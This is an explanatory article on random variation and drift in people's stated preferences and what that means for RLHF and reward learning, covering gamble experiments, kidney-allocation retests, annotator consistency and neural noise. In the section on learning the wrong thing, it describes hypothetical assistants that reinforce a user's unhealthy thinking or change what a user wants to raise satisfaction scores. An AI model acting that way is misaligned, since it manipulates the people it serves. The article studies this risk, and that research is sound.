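# Random variation in human choices and changing declared values: causes, measurement and models for preference learning

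## What is the problem, and what do noise and drift mean here?

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, even on subjects they care a great deal about. Psychologists and economists have long studied this variation, and more recently AI researchers have too. Some of it disappears within seconds, some lasts about as long as a mood, and some reflects a permanent change in what a person wants. The difference matters in preference learning, the branch of machine learning that uses people's choices and ratings to work out what an AI system should aim for.

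Suppose Nadia rates how important a high income is to her on a scale from 0 to 100. She says 70 on Monday and 62 on Friday. Five years later, she answers the same question in another survey and says 35. Her values may have barely changed during the week and then changed over the five years, but we can't tell from three answers. She may have slept badly before Friday's survey, or she may only know her own view to within ten points either way. She may have answered 35 in the week after a quarrel with her boss. Or she may have moved somewhere cheap and learned that she needs less money than she had thought, in which case her answer changed for good while the things she wanted the money for stayed the same. Someone acting on Nadia's behalf would do different things in each case.

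### The terms

Philosophers and economists usually treat preferences as a ranking of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* starts from two relations: strict preference, where a person holds A to be better than B, and indifference, where she holds them equal in value. Most models represent the ranking by giving each option a number, called its utility. The ranking can have gaps. In the encyclopedia's example, a person may be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If a survey forces her to pick, she will still give an answer, but she may well give the other one next time.

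A declared value is what a person, when asked, says she wants or thinks is right. Nadia's 70 is a declared value. If she turns down a better-paid job the following month, her choice suggests something different from what she said, even if neither her answer nor what she wants has changed.

Choice noise is variation between answers to the same question that does not persist and that the options do not explain. A transient state is a condition such as mood, hunger or fatigue, which shifts many answers together for minutes to days and then passes. Preference drift is a lasting change in the preferences or values behind the answers. (Decision scientists also give the name "drift" to a parameter in models of how a single choice unfolds. That parameter has nothing to do with changing values.)

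Systematic bias pushes answers in the same direction whenever the same feature of the question or setting is present, but it is easy to mistake for noise. In the classic example, people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", though the facts are identical. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list such framing effects alongside loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and anchoring (being influenced by a number seen earlier). They point out that a model of people as rational choosers plus random error accounts for none of these.

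| Source of variation | How long it lasts | Does averaging remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | A single answer | Yes, even within one sitting |
| Transient state | Minutes to days | Only across separate occasions |
| Systematic bias | As long as the wording, order or habit behind it | No, though varying the wording or order can expose it |
| Preference drift | Until the values change again | No: averaging blends the old values with the new |

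Some evidence suggests that the inconsistency in real training data is partly bias. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of the kind that developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgments. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators (the people who supply the ratings), the majority verdict on what counts as harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Noise scattered evenly around each person's real view should mostly cancel in the averages, so removing it should not move them that far. But the filter also removes those annotators' real views, and they may hold different values from consistent annotators, so the shift is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears.

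### Splitting an answer into parts

A simple sum captures most of this:

answer = lasting value + transient state + momentary noise

or, for an answer given at time *t*,

*y*(*t*) = *v*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

Here *v* is the lasting value, *s* is the effect of the person's current state, and *e* is the noise in that one answer. The lasting value also has a *t* because it may change, though more slowly than the other two terms.

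Psychologists have used a version of this sum for decades, called latent state-trait theory. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes* (Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman, 2016) applies it to the moods of 338 smokers who were about to quit. It treats each rating as the sum of a stable level, a deviation particular to that occasion, and random error. Each smoker has one stable level before the quit date and a separate one after it, to allow for a lasting change. Each deviation can also depend on the one before it, since a mood typically lasts at least a few hours and ratings taken close together share it. *Longitudinal relations between child emotional difficulties and parent-child closeness* applies another model to families, which splits the lasting part into a component that never changes and one whose value partly carries over from one occasion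 to the next.

Nadia's answers are hard to interpret because more than one set of parts adds up to them. In one account, her lasting value was 66 during the first week and 36 five years later. Tiredness took 5 points off her Friday answer, and noise of a few points explains the remaining differences. In another account, her lasting value was 55 throughout. An ambitious mood in the first week added 10 points on Monday and 5 on Friday, and a miserable stretch five years later took off 15. The noise in the three answers was +5, +2 and −5. Both accounts give 70, 62 and 35. The average of these answers, about 56, is very close to her lasting value in the second account, but in the first it is a value she held at neither time.

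Averaging more answers reduces the effect of noise, but it reduces the effect of her state only if the answers are spread over time. Suppose noise typically moves one of her answers by 10 points and her state moves it by 5. If she answers twenty times in one sitting, and forgets each answer before giving the next, averaging cuts the noise to about 2 points, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The state still moves the average by 5, since all twenty answers share it. If she gives the twenty answers on twenty well-separated days instead, the state's contribution falls to about 1 point. Epstein found this pattern across several kinds of response in 1979, with reliability rising as he pooled more occasions, according to *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* (2019).

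Many researchers have missed the point about a single sitting. Schmidt, Le and Ilies (2003) showed that the most common measure of a questionnaire's reliability, Cronbach's alpha, compares answers to different items on one occasion and so misses error from passing states. Alpha therefore overstates reliability, and the missing error was especially large for traits that concern emotion. Drift sets a different limit. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* explains that, in tests of mental performance, if a person's average has shifted between two test days, no number of extra trials on each day will bring the correlation between the days up to 1.

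Averaging also assumes that the person has an underlying opinion to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues return to a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse, that answers to some political questions correlated so weakly from one survey to the next that many respondents probably had no opinion, even though they answered. An annotator who gives wildly different scores to the same routine greeting probably has no real opinion either, so her average score means little. But if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the variation can reflect real considerations that weigh more on some days than on others, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that treating it as a weak preference for A is defensible.

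### How a machine learns a goal from comparisons

Reward learning means inferring a numerical goal for an AI system from a person's choices, ratings or actions. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. For example, it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the procedure that many later systems follow. A program controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game starts by acting more or less at random. A person watches two clips of this, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns to score each moment of behaviour so that the clip people picked tends to have the higher total. The program then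 trains to earn as high a score as it can. As its behaviour improves, people compare new clips and the cycle repeats. The team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human comparisons. Training a chatbot works in much the same way, with two written responses in place of the clips.

Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. A logistic formula converts the gap between two clips' scores into the probability that a person will choose the better clip, so the method allows for noise in people's choices. To account for blunders, they also assume that 10% of answers are coin flips, so the predicted chance of choosing the worse clip never falls below about 5%.

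The method makes no comparable allowance for change over time. Each entry in the team's database contains two clips and a judgment, but no date. Suppose a person chooses A over B fifty times, changes her mind for good, and then chooses B over A fifty times. The scores that best fit her hundred answers are equal, so the model treats her as indifferent between A and B, although she never was. Without dates, her answers would look much the same as those of a person who had no preference and tossed a coin each time.

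### Three ways to learn the wrong thing

A system that asks only once has a worse problem, because its single answer mixes the lasting value, the mood of the day and the noise, with no way to separate them. If Nadia's 70 came from an ambitious Monday, the system will pursue that day's goals from then on. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Moral Change or Noise?* that one-time elicitation is the standard way to build moral preferences into AI. They asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions within about two weeks, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. People changed their answers to repeated cases 6–20% of the time on average, which makes a single session an unreliable basis for a model. For the least steady participants, in three of four tests, a model trained on one session made more errors on sessions further from it in time. Some of that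 decay may come from fluctuating attention rather than new convictions, since two weeks is a short time for anyone's morals to change.

Even a perfectly measured answer becomes outdated when the person's values change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user named Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. Training then rewards the chatbot for encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie was bound to question them later. They call this reward lock-in. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a snapshot of changing preferences can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. A system that dismisses every later change as noise has the same problem, because it will keep acting on the values Nadia held five years ago however often she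 corrects it.

Carroll and colleagues also give an example against always following the newest answer. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. Obeying the later request overrides an instruction she gave because she expected to make such a request. If developers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, easing her worries about her health may score higher than urging her to eat well, so the training may favour an assistant that changes what she wants. People disagree about which of Alice's preferences should prevail, and measuring noise will not settle the disagreement.

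Often nobody can tell which kind of change has occurred. Some participants in the kidney study based their choices on fewer and fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations, which the choices alone do not distinguish. The participants may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case a system should rely on the early answers. Or they may have been working out what they really thought, in which case it should rely on the late ones.

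### In defence of fixed preferences

Assuming that each person has one fixed set of preferences lets engineers pool all their data and fit a single score. This works well when one option is plainly better than the other, but less well when the two are close. Suppose a person values two options at 80 and 30, and independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 10 points affects each value. She will pick the worse option about once in five thousand choices, and her values could drift by 10 points without changing the ranking. If the values are 55 and 50 instead, she will pick the worse option more than a third of the time, and the same drift can reverse her preference.

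The backflip is an easy case. Christiano and colleagues collected the human comparisons for each task in between 30 minutes and 5 hours, so the raters' values had little time to drift, and a rater in any mood would prefer a robot that flips to one that flails. Ghafouri and colleagues criticize the usual approach but agree that many annotation tasks are like this. They consider it a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, already hold views that persist across time and context, and are asked in a way that does not distort those views. They worry that developers increasingly ask annotators about political neutrality, emotional support and controversial advice, where the options are often close and many people have not yet made up their minds.

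## How often do people answer the same question differently?

Economists and psychologists first measured this inconsistency with gambles, because they can specify a gamble exactly and offer it again unchanged. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered students and National Guardsmen the same small bets on poker dice over many sessions. As the prize grew, each person accepted more often, rather than switching at a fixed threshold from always refusing to always accepting. Over a middle range of prizes, the same person sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same bet.

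Later experimenters asked people to choose between two gambles. In 1969 Amos Tversky presented ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and many people did not always choose the same gamble from a given pair. John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people to choose from the same 100 pairs on two separate days, and roughly a quarter of the answers changed (*Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, 1994).

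### Switching on purpose

In these experiments the repeats came far apart, so that people would treat each one as a new question. This makes it hard to tell why they switched. Their tastes may have changed between repeats, or they may have misjudged the options one of the times. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested a third explanation, that people switch because they want to.

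Giving different answers to the same question can make sense as a hedge. Suppose Omar can't decide how cautious to be with money. Gamble A is worth 10 to him and gamble B is worth 4 if he judges them boldly, but these values swap if he judges them cautiously. If he scores every option by the lower of its two values, A and B both get 4. A coin flip between them averages 7 on either judgment, so he prefers the flip to both gambles. (This simplifies the model that Agranov and Ortoleva use.) If someone asks him the same question several times and pays him for only one answer, picked at random, he can create the same coin flip by answering A half the time and B the other half.

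Agranov and Ortoleva ran the experiment in two main parts. In one, they spread three repeats of each question among other questions and didn't tell people that any would be repeated. In the other, they asked each question three times in a row and told people about the repetition in advance. They paid people for one randomly chosen round. For some questions, people could also pay a small fee to have a computerised coin flip choose between the two gambles.

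When the repeats were spread out, 90% of participants switched answers at least once, and 71% did when the repeats came in a row. Switching between repeats in a row is hard to explain by a change of taste or by misjudgment, because little changes in the few seconds between identical questions, and a person who knows the question is the same can repeat her answer. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% said they had switched deliberately, usually to hedge or diversify. The share of participants who paid for the coin flip at least once was 29%.

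Error and shifting tastes still play a role. About 23% of participants switched only when the repeats were far apart, as either explanation would predict. Agranov and Ortoleva also concede that their test depends on an assumption about timing. If people's tastes change at random with every question, even one they know is a repeat, the results are compatible with ordinary random variation. The questionnaire doesn't settle this, since people can invent reasons for choices they made without any. Paying for a coin flip is better evidence, but fewer than a third of participants did it.

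Deliberate switching isn't always sensible either. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen gave people twenty simultaneous repeats of the same choice, in games and in individual decisions. People who mixed their answers in one setting tended to mix them in others. A sizable fraction mixed even when one option was better whatever happened. Hedging doesn't explain that, and most theories in which people prefer to randomise don't allow for it.

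Agranov and Ortoleva also found switching in questions that didn't involve gambles. In short follow-up experiments, participants answered the same question three times in a row. 34% switched when choosing between amounts of money at different dates, and 42% switched when dividing money among other participants. Raising the stakes tenfold on one of the original gambles made little difference, and half of the participants still switched.

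If Omar answers A, B and A to the same question, a preference-learning system that treats his answers as a preference plus noise will conclude that he mildly prefers A. But he may want a mixture, in which case giving him A every time would be a mistake.

### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

People might answer moral questions more consistently than they choose between money gambles. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each participant faced 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 people recruited for Study One and 52 of the 82 recruited for Study Two. They also excluded any session in which a participant failed an attention check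 by giving the kidney to a patient whose life the transplant would shorten.

Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The team designed three to be easy and three to be controversial, and shuffled their layout to make them harder to recognise. In one easy pair from Study Two, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second 10. The first also had an elderly dependent, could work afterwards and was less overweight, and both had waited equally long. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 20 years and could work 40 hours a week, but was obese. The second would gain 10 years and could work 20 hours a week, but had waited two years longer and had an elderly dependent. Participants as a group split 53 to 47 on this pair.

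Boerstler and colleagues measured response stability, the share of times a person gave their most frequent answer to a repeated question. In Study Two, it averaged 99.0% to 99.6% for the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% for the hard ones. Individuals ranged from 50% to 100% on the hard pairs, and only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six consistently. The difference was smaller in Study One, about 99% against 90–95%, but two of its three supposedly controversial pairs did not divide people much. In Keswani and colleagues' larger kidney study, people changed 6–20% of their answers, which is a similar range.

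The timing data suggest that carelessness doesn't explain why people changed their answers. On the hard pairs, people took longer over their atypical answers (11 to 14 seconds on average) than over their usual ones (9 to 10 seconds), and keeping only the slower answers didn't raise stability. Slips of the mouse can't explain much either, because people in Study Two were asked to confirm every choice and changed fewer than 2% of them. People also didn't seem overwhelmed by the number of facts, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the hard pairs did, and its stability was still 99%.

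The closeness of a choice did predict switching. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the hard pairs, people with a wider gap between the two patients' scores were more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Some of this correlation may be circular, because about a fifth of the choices used to estimate the weights came from the repeated pairs, and splitting answers on a pair tends to pull its two estimated scores together.

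In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with gambles, participants also switched almost exclusively on hard questions, meaning those where neither gamble was clearly better. But the estimated difference in value between the gambles did little to predict who switched, so closeness in value may not fully explain switching. Hard gambles and hard kidney cases both force people to trade one advantage against another, and a person can be torn over a trade-off without valuing the two sides almost equally.

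This is a problem for anyone training a system on such choices. People answer easy pairs consistently, but nearly everyone gives the same answers, so these pairs reveal little about how people's values differ. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the hard pairs show where a person draws the line, but her answers to them are the least reliable.

### How much of the change is real?

Six pairs are too few to show much, so Boerstler and colleagues also looked at all the answers in each session. They trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session, then used it to predict that person's choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in Study Two). If a participant decides in the same way every day, the models of that person should mostly make the same predictions. With random forests (a method that combines the votes of many decision trees), two models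 of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. This makes it look as though people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

A control makes this result much less striking. The team simulated a chooser who always favoured whoever had waited longer, broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, then by years of life gained, and so on. They gave this chooser the same pairs that the participants had seen and trained models on its answers. These models agreed with one another only 88.6% of the time. Each session contains about 60 answers, too few to pin down a rule exactly, so two models of the same person will differ even if that person never changes.

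About 11 of the roughly 20 points of disagreement between models of the same real person would remain even if people were perfectly consistent. With logistic regression, a simpler method, the gap between real people and the simulation was narrower, with agreement of 82.7% for real people and 89.3% for the simulation.

Boerstler and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap that participants changed how they made decisions between sessions, but random errors could explain part of it. The simulated chooser never makes a mistake, whereas a real person with fixed priorities will sometimes pick the patient she usually wouldn't. Those stray answers enter the training data and make her models differ more. Showing that priorities themselves changed would require a simulation with as much choice noise as people show on the repeated pairs. The simulated rule may also be easier or harder to learn from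 60 answers than the rules real people use.

### From stability to disagreement

Researchers report inconsistency in several ways, and the numbers can look further apart than they are. Take a person with 86% stability on some question, meaning that she chooses A 86% of the time and B 14% of the time. If we pick two occasions at random, she may have said A and then B, or B and then A. Assuming that her answers are independent, the chance that they differ is

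2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.24.

A person who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give different answers on about 24% of pairs of occasions, which is close to what Hey and Orme found with gambles. A study reporting 86% stability and one reporting reversals about a quarter of the time can therefore be describing the same behavior.

The formula applies to one person, and using it on a group average gives too high a figure. Suppose half of a group never switches answers and the other half has 72% stability. Average stability is again 86%, but people in the first half never disagree with themselves and those in the second half do so about 40% of the time, which averages to 20%. Stability varied about this much among Boerstler and colleagues' participants, so their typical rate of self-disagreement on the hard pairs was probably nearer 20% than 24%.

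Agranov and Ortoleva's 90% is also a different kind of number, because it counts people who switched at least once on any question. When someone answers a two-option question three times and the answers are not all the same, exactly two of the three possible pairs of answers disagree. Participants tended to switch on at least half of the hard questions, so at least a third of the pairs of answers to those questions disagreed. That is more than in the kidney study, but the gap is much smaller than 90% suggests.

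Stability is the share of a person's answers that match their more common one, so with two options it can't fall below 50%. This makes low scores easy to misread, since someone who answers ten times by tossing a coin will score about 62% on average. Stability also ignores the order of answers. Someone who permanently changes her mind after seven of ten sessions scores 70%, the same as someone who gives three stray answers at random.

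### The people whose ratings train AI systems

Developers who train AI systems on human judgments usually do not know how often annotators answer the same question differently, because they rarely ask an annotator the same thing twice. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of research on language processing, which lists more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Many of the other papers involve no annotation, so the share among relevant papers is higher, but still tiny. More than half of the 56 dealt with machine translation. Fifteen gave too little information to tell how long annotators waited before seeing an item again. Most of the rest repeated items within a single session, when people may remember their earlier answers.

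Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest, in which people labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another, and did so again two weeks later. The 16 people who finished both rounds gave the same label 74.2% of the time, while two different people agreed 66.7% of the time. People were not reliably more consistent on tasks with supposedly objective answers. They repeated their label on 72.6% of the items about whether one sentence followed from another and 74.4% of those about offensiveness.

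These 16 people reversed themselves about as often as Hey and Orme's gamblers, but the team had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed, so ordinary texts would probably produce fewer reversals. The team also hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would separate ambiguous texts, where people contradict themselves, from subjective ones, where each person is consistent but people differ. But when two researchers sorted the texts by hand into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward, they often disagreed with each other, and the resulting groups did not differ significantly in either kind of agreement.

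Language models used as judges also answer the same question differently. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models to compare the same chatbot conversations three times under identical settings. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. They note that existing benchmarks contain no data on how consistent the human judges are with themselves, so the models' consistency can't be compared with that of humans.

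Ghafouri and colleagues used software to search two existing datasets for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is not robust, however, since an appendix that uses a far larger pool of pairs puts it at 54.9%.

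Similar prompts also don't always ask the same question. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical chatbot replies. In the others, the person may have scored the replies differently because one was better. Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed these down to 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same. In one, an annotator scored a chatbot's polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that the annotator had no real preference to express in 25 of the 44 cases, and had formed a judgment on the spot from conflicting considerations in 14. They inferred this from the content, since nobody asked the annotators what they had been thinking.

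The 44 cases show that large swings in scores happen, but not how often. The team selected only cases where the scores differed by 15 points or more, which excluded any exact repeat that someone scored consistently. Calculating a rate of inconsistency would require the number of consistent repeats as well.

PluriHarms shows the effect of wording more clearly. It included three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. For a request about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the change of wording lowered the average rating from 80 to 65, which is a systematic bias. For a request about how to look for weaknesses in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the average only moved from 48 to 49 because the changes nearly cancelled out,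 as noise would.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

The most consequential claim is that inconsistent annotators see less harm. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between annotators' inconsistency and their average harm ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. This gap is the source of the 13-point shift mentioned earlier, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. If the claim is right, a system trained on all the ratings will be more permissive than the most consistent annotators would like.

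An annotator's inconsistency here is how much her ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, divided by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. It doesn't measure whether she would rate the same prompt the same way twice. Suppose two people rate four prompts on one theme. Ana thinks the whole subject is dangerous and gives 95, 90, 100 and 95. Ben thinks an academic question is much less harmful than a request for instructions and gives 20, 40, 80 and 95. Ben's average is lower, and if their ratings vary equally on random sets of prompts, he also counts as more inconsistent. Yet he might give exactly the same four scores next week. So some of the correlation may reflect people who draw finer distinctions rather than people who waver.

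The same doubt applies to the 18.6% of majority verdicts that flipped after filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The appendix with these counts doesn't connect them to the 18.6%. Since using either half changes some verdicts, the flips alone don't show that the more consistent half is closer to the truth.

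One way to test whether filtering helps would be to train reward models on the filtered and unfiltered ratings and compare how well they predict what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues leave this question open. Screening people in advance is unlikely to help, because age, education, politics and a range of psychological measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency in their study.

They recommend building real repeats into the work instead. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items and see 100 of them a second time, which adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that is too few to judge individuals. With 20 repeats, someone who truly agrees with herself 75% of the time could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. With 100 repeats, the range narrows to about 67% to 83%.

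## How does randomness in the brain reach a choice?

People contradict themselves even on questions that have a correct answer, where hedging gains them nothing. This is partly because brain cells vary in their response to the same input. The variation begins with single molecules, and some of it affects the choice.

### From molecules to spikes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron fires a spike when the voltage across its membrane rises far enough. That voltage depends on ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through when open. O'Donnell and van Rossum (2014), in *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels*, explain that heat makes each channel open and close at random moments.

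The effect depends on how many channels there are. If each channel is open 10% of the time, a patch of membrane with 10,000 channels will have about 1,000 open at any moment, give or take 30, or 3%. A patch with 100 channels will have about 10 open, give or take 3, or 30%. Channel noise therefore matters most in the thin branches of a neuron, where there are few channels. When O'Donnell and van Rossum simulated a standard model of a nerve fibre, small patches of membrane fired spikes without any input, while patches larger than about 400 square micrometres almost never did.

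A second source of noise is the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. A spike that arrives at a synapse often fails to release any of the chemical that carries the signal across. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, cite estimates that a single synapse between large cortical neurons of one type responds to about 50% of spikes in a slice of tissue, and perhaps only 10% in a living animal. Two connected neurons usually share several synapses, which makes a spike more likely to get through. But if they share five and each works 10% of the time, independently, 59% of the first neuron's spikes will still have no effect on the second.

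To see how these sources combine, Nolte and colleagues built a detailed simulation of a small piece of a rat's sensory cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They ran it, saved its exact state, and restarted it twice from that state with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as those in two unrelated runs. Synaptic failures alone produced nearly the same result, while channel noise alone made the runs diverge much more slowly.

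The simulation included random channels in only 1,137 of the neurons, so it may understate the channels' importance, although synaptic noise dominated even in those neurons. *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2007) gives channels a larger role, attributing to them about half of the spike-timing precision that neurons lost under noisy conditions. That figure comes from tests run just after the neurons received noisy input, which alters the state of their channels, so some of this "channel noise" is an after-effect of the earlier input.

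Small disturbances also grow. Nolte and colleagues removed all the randomness from their simulation and added a single extra spike to one neuron. The activity of the whole network still diverged from what it had been without the spike, though more slowly than when the simulation included randomness. In a network like this, one failed synapse can eventually change which neurons fire and when.

### Why averaging does not remove the noise

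Averaging across many neurons would remove most of this randomness if the neurons varied independently. Suppose *N* neurons respond to how much Nadia likes a job offer, and each response varies independently around the right level with variance σ². The variance of their average is then σ²/*N*. With 1,000 neurons, the typical error of the average is about 3% of a single neuron's.

But neurons share inputs, so they do not vary independently. When one neuron fails to fire, all the neurons it feeds miss the same spike. Let ρ be the correlation between any two neurons' responses. The variance of the sum then has two parts, *N*σ² from the neurons taken singly and *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ² from all the pairs. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

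σ²[1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ρ].

For 1,000 neurons with a correlation of 0.1, the bracket is 0.001 + 0.0999 = 0.1009. Its square root is about 0.32, so the typical error is about 32% of a single neuron's. That is about ten times what it would be if the neurons were independent, and the 1,000 neurons together are about as precise as ten independent ones. With a million neurons the error would still be about 32%, because the variance levels off at ρσ².

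Extra neurons also consume energy. *Efficiently irrational* (Glimcher, 2022) attributes inconsistent choice to a trade-off between representing values precisely and conserving metabolic energy.

The formula somewhat overstates the problem, because a choice depends on a comparison. If the same fluctuation raises Nadia's valuation of two job offers equally, it cancels out. Shared noise affects her choice only when it favours one offer over the other. Suppose separate groups of 1,000 neurons respond to each offer, and neurons in different groups are also correlated at 0.1. The variance of the difference between the two averages is then 2σ²(1 − ρ)/*N*, or only 0.0018σ². The formula also gives every neuron equal weight, and a brain that relied more on the neurons that carry more information could do better.

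Still, averaging across all 31,346 neurons did not remove the noise in the simulation. The mean voltage diverged between the two runs, as the individual voltages did.

### How noisy evidence becomes a choice

Psychologists often describe the last step with the diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough to decide. The model represents Nadia's evidence about two job offers, A and B, as a running total that starts at zero. The total rises when something favours A and falls when something favours B. She chooses A if the total reaches an upper bound, +*a*, and B if it reaches a lower bound, −*a*.

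On average, the total moves at a rate *v*, which depends on how much better one job is than the other:

*v* = *k*(*u*A − *u*B).

Here *u*A and *u*B are the utilities of the two jobs, and *k* sets how strongly their difference affects the evidence. Noise of size *s* randomly shifts the total, so the total sometimes reaches the wrong bound first.

We can calculate how often this happens in a simplified version where the total moves in equal steps, up with probability *p* and down with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, and each bound is *n* steps from the start. Any path that ends at the upper bound has *n* more upward steps than downward ones. Reversing every step gives a path that ends at the lower bound, with (*q*/*p*)ⁿ times the probability of the original. This pairs each path to A with exactly one path to B, so the odds of choosing A over B are (*p*/*q*)ⁿ to 1. If *p* is 0.55 and the bounds are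 11 steps away, the odds are about 9 to 1, so a slight bias in each step leads Nadia to choose A 90% of the time.

The diffusion model is the limit of this walk as the steps become very small. Let each step have size *d* and take time *t*. To match the model's average movement, (*p* − *q*)*d* must equal *vt*, and to match its noise, *d*² must equal *s*²*t*. Together these give *p* − *q* = *vd*/*s*². When *p* and *q* are nearly equal, the logarithm of *p*/*q* is close to 2(*p* − *q*), or 2*vd*/*s*². The bound is *n* = *a*/*d* steps away, so the logarithm of the odds is *n* times this, and *d* cancels to leave 2*av*/*s*². Turning the odds back into a probability gives

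P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²)).

If we replace *v* with *k*(*u*A − *u*B), this becomes

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(*u*A − *u*B))), with β = 2*ak*/*s*².

This is a logistic choice rule, the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues use to turn the gap between two clips' scores into a probability. The number β is the consistency parameter, which sets how reliably a person chooses the better option. The diffusion model explains what β might consist of. Suppose Nadia starts with a 90% chance of choosing the better job:

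| Change | Effect on β | Chance of choosing the better job |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 90% |
| Noise *s* doubles | Falls to a quarter | 63% |
| Sensitivity *k* halves | Falls to half | 75% |
| Bounds *a* move half as far away | Falls to half | 75% |
| Bounds *a* move twice as far away | Doubles | 99% |

Doubling the noise has such a large effect because β depends on the square of *s*. The odds fall from 9:1 to about 1.7:1, where 1.7 is the fourth root of 9. Moving the bounds further away makes Nadia more reliable, but she takes longer to decide.

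Anyone who sees only her choices can estimate β but cannot tell which part of it changed. A low β could mean that her evidence is noisy, that she is in a hurry, or that the difference between the jobs has little influence on her while she decides. Response times can help distinguish these explanations.

### Where the noise enters

The diffusion model has a single noise term, but the noise could come from misperceiving the options, from weighing them, or from carrying out the decision. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) used a card game to separate these sources. Participants saw 2 to 16 cards, about three per second, each with a tilted pattern, and then said which of two or three decks the cards came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but the decks overlapped so much that participants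 could learn little from one card and had to combine information from several.

The variability of participants' choices rose almost linearly with the number of cards they saw. Noise in weighing each card would produce this pattern because it builds up, so its variance should be eight times as large after 16 cards as after 2. Errors made only at the final step, such as pressing the wrong button, could not be the main source, because they would make choices equally variable after 2 cards and after 16.

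Errors in perceiving the tilts would build up too, but they could explain people's mistakes only if people couldn't distinguish tilts less than about 20 degrees apart. This is implausible, because in a second experiment, the team sometimes asked about the last card alone, and people could distinguish tilts about 2.4 degrees apart. The remaining explanation is imprecise weighing, which Drugowitsch and colleagues estimate wasted about 30% of the information in each card.

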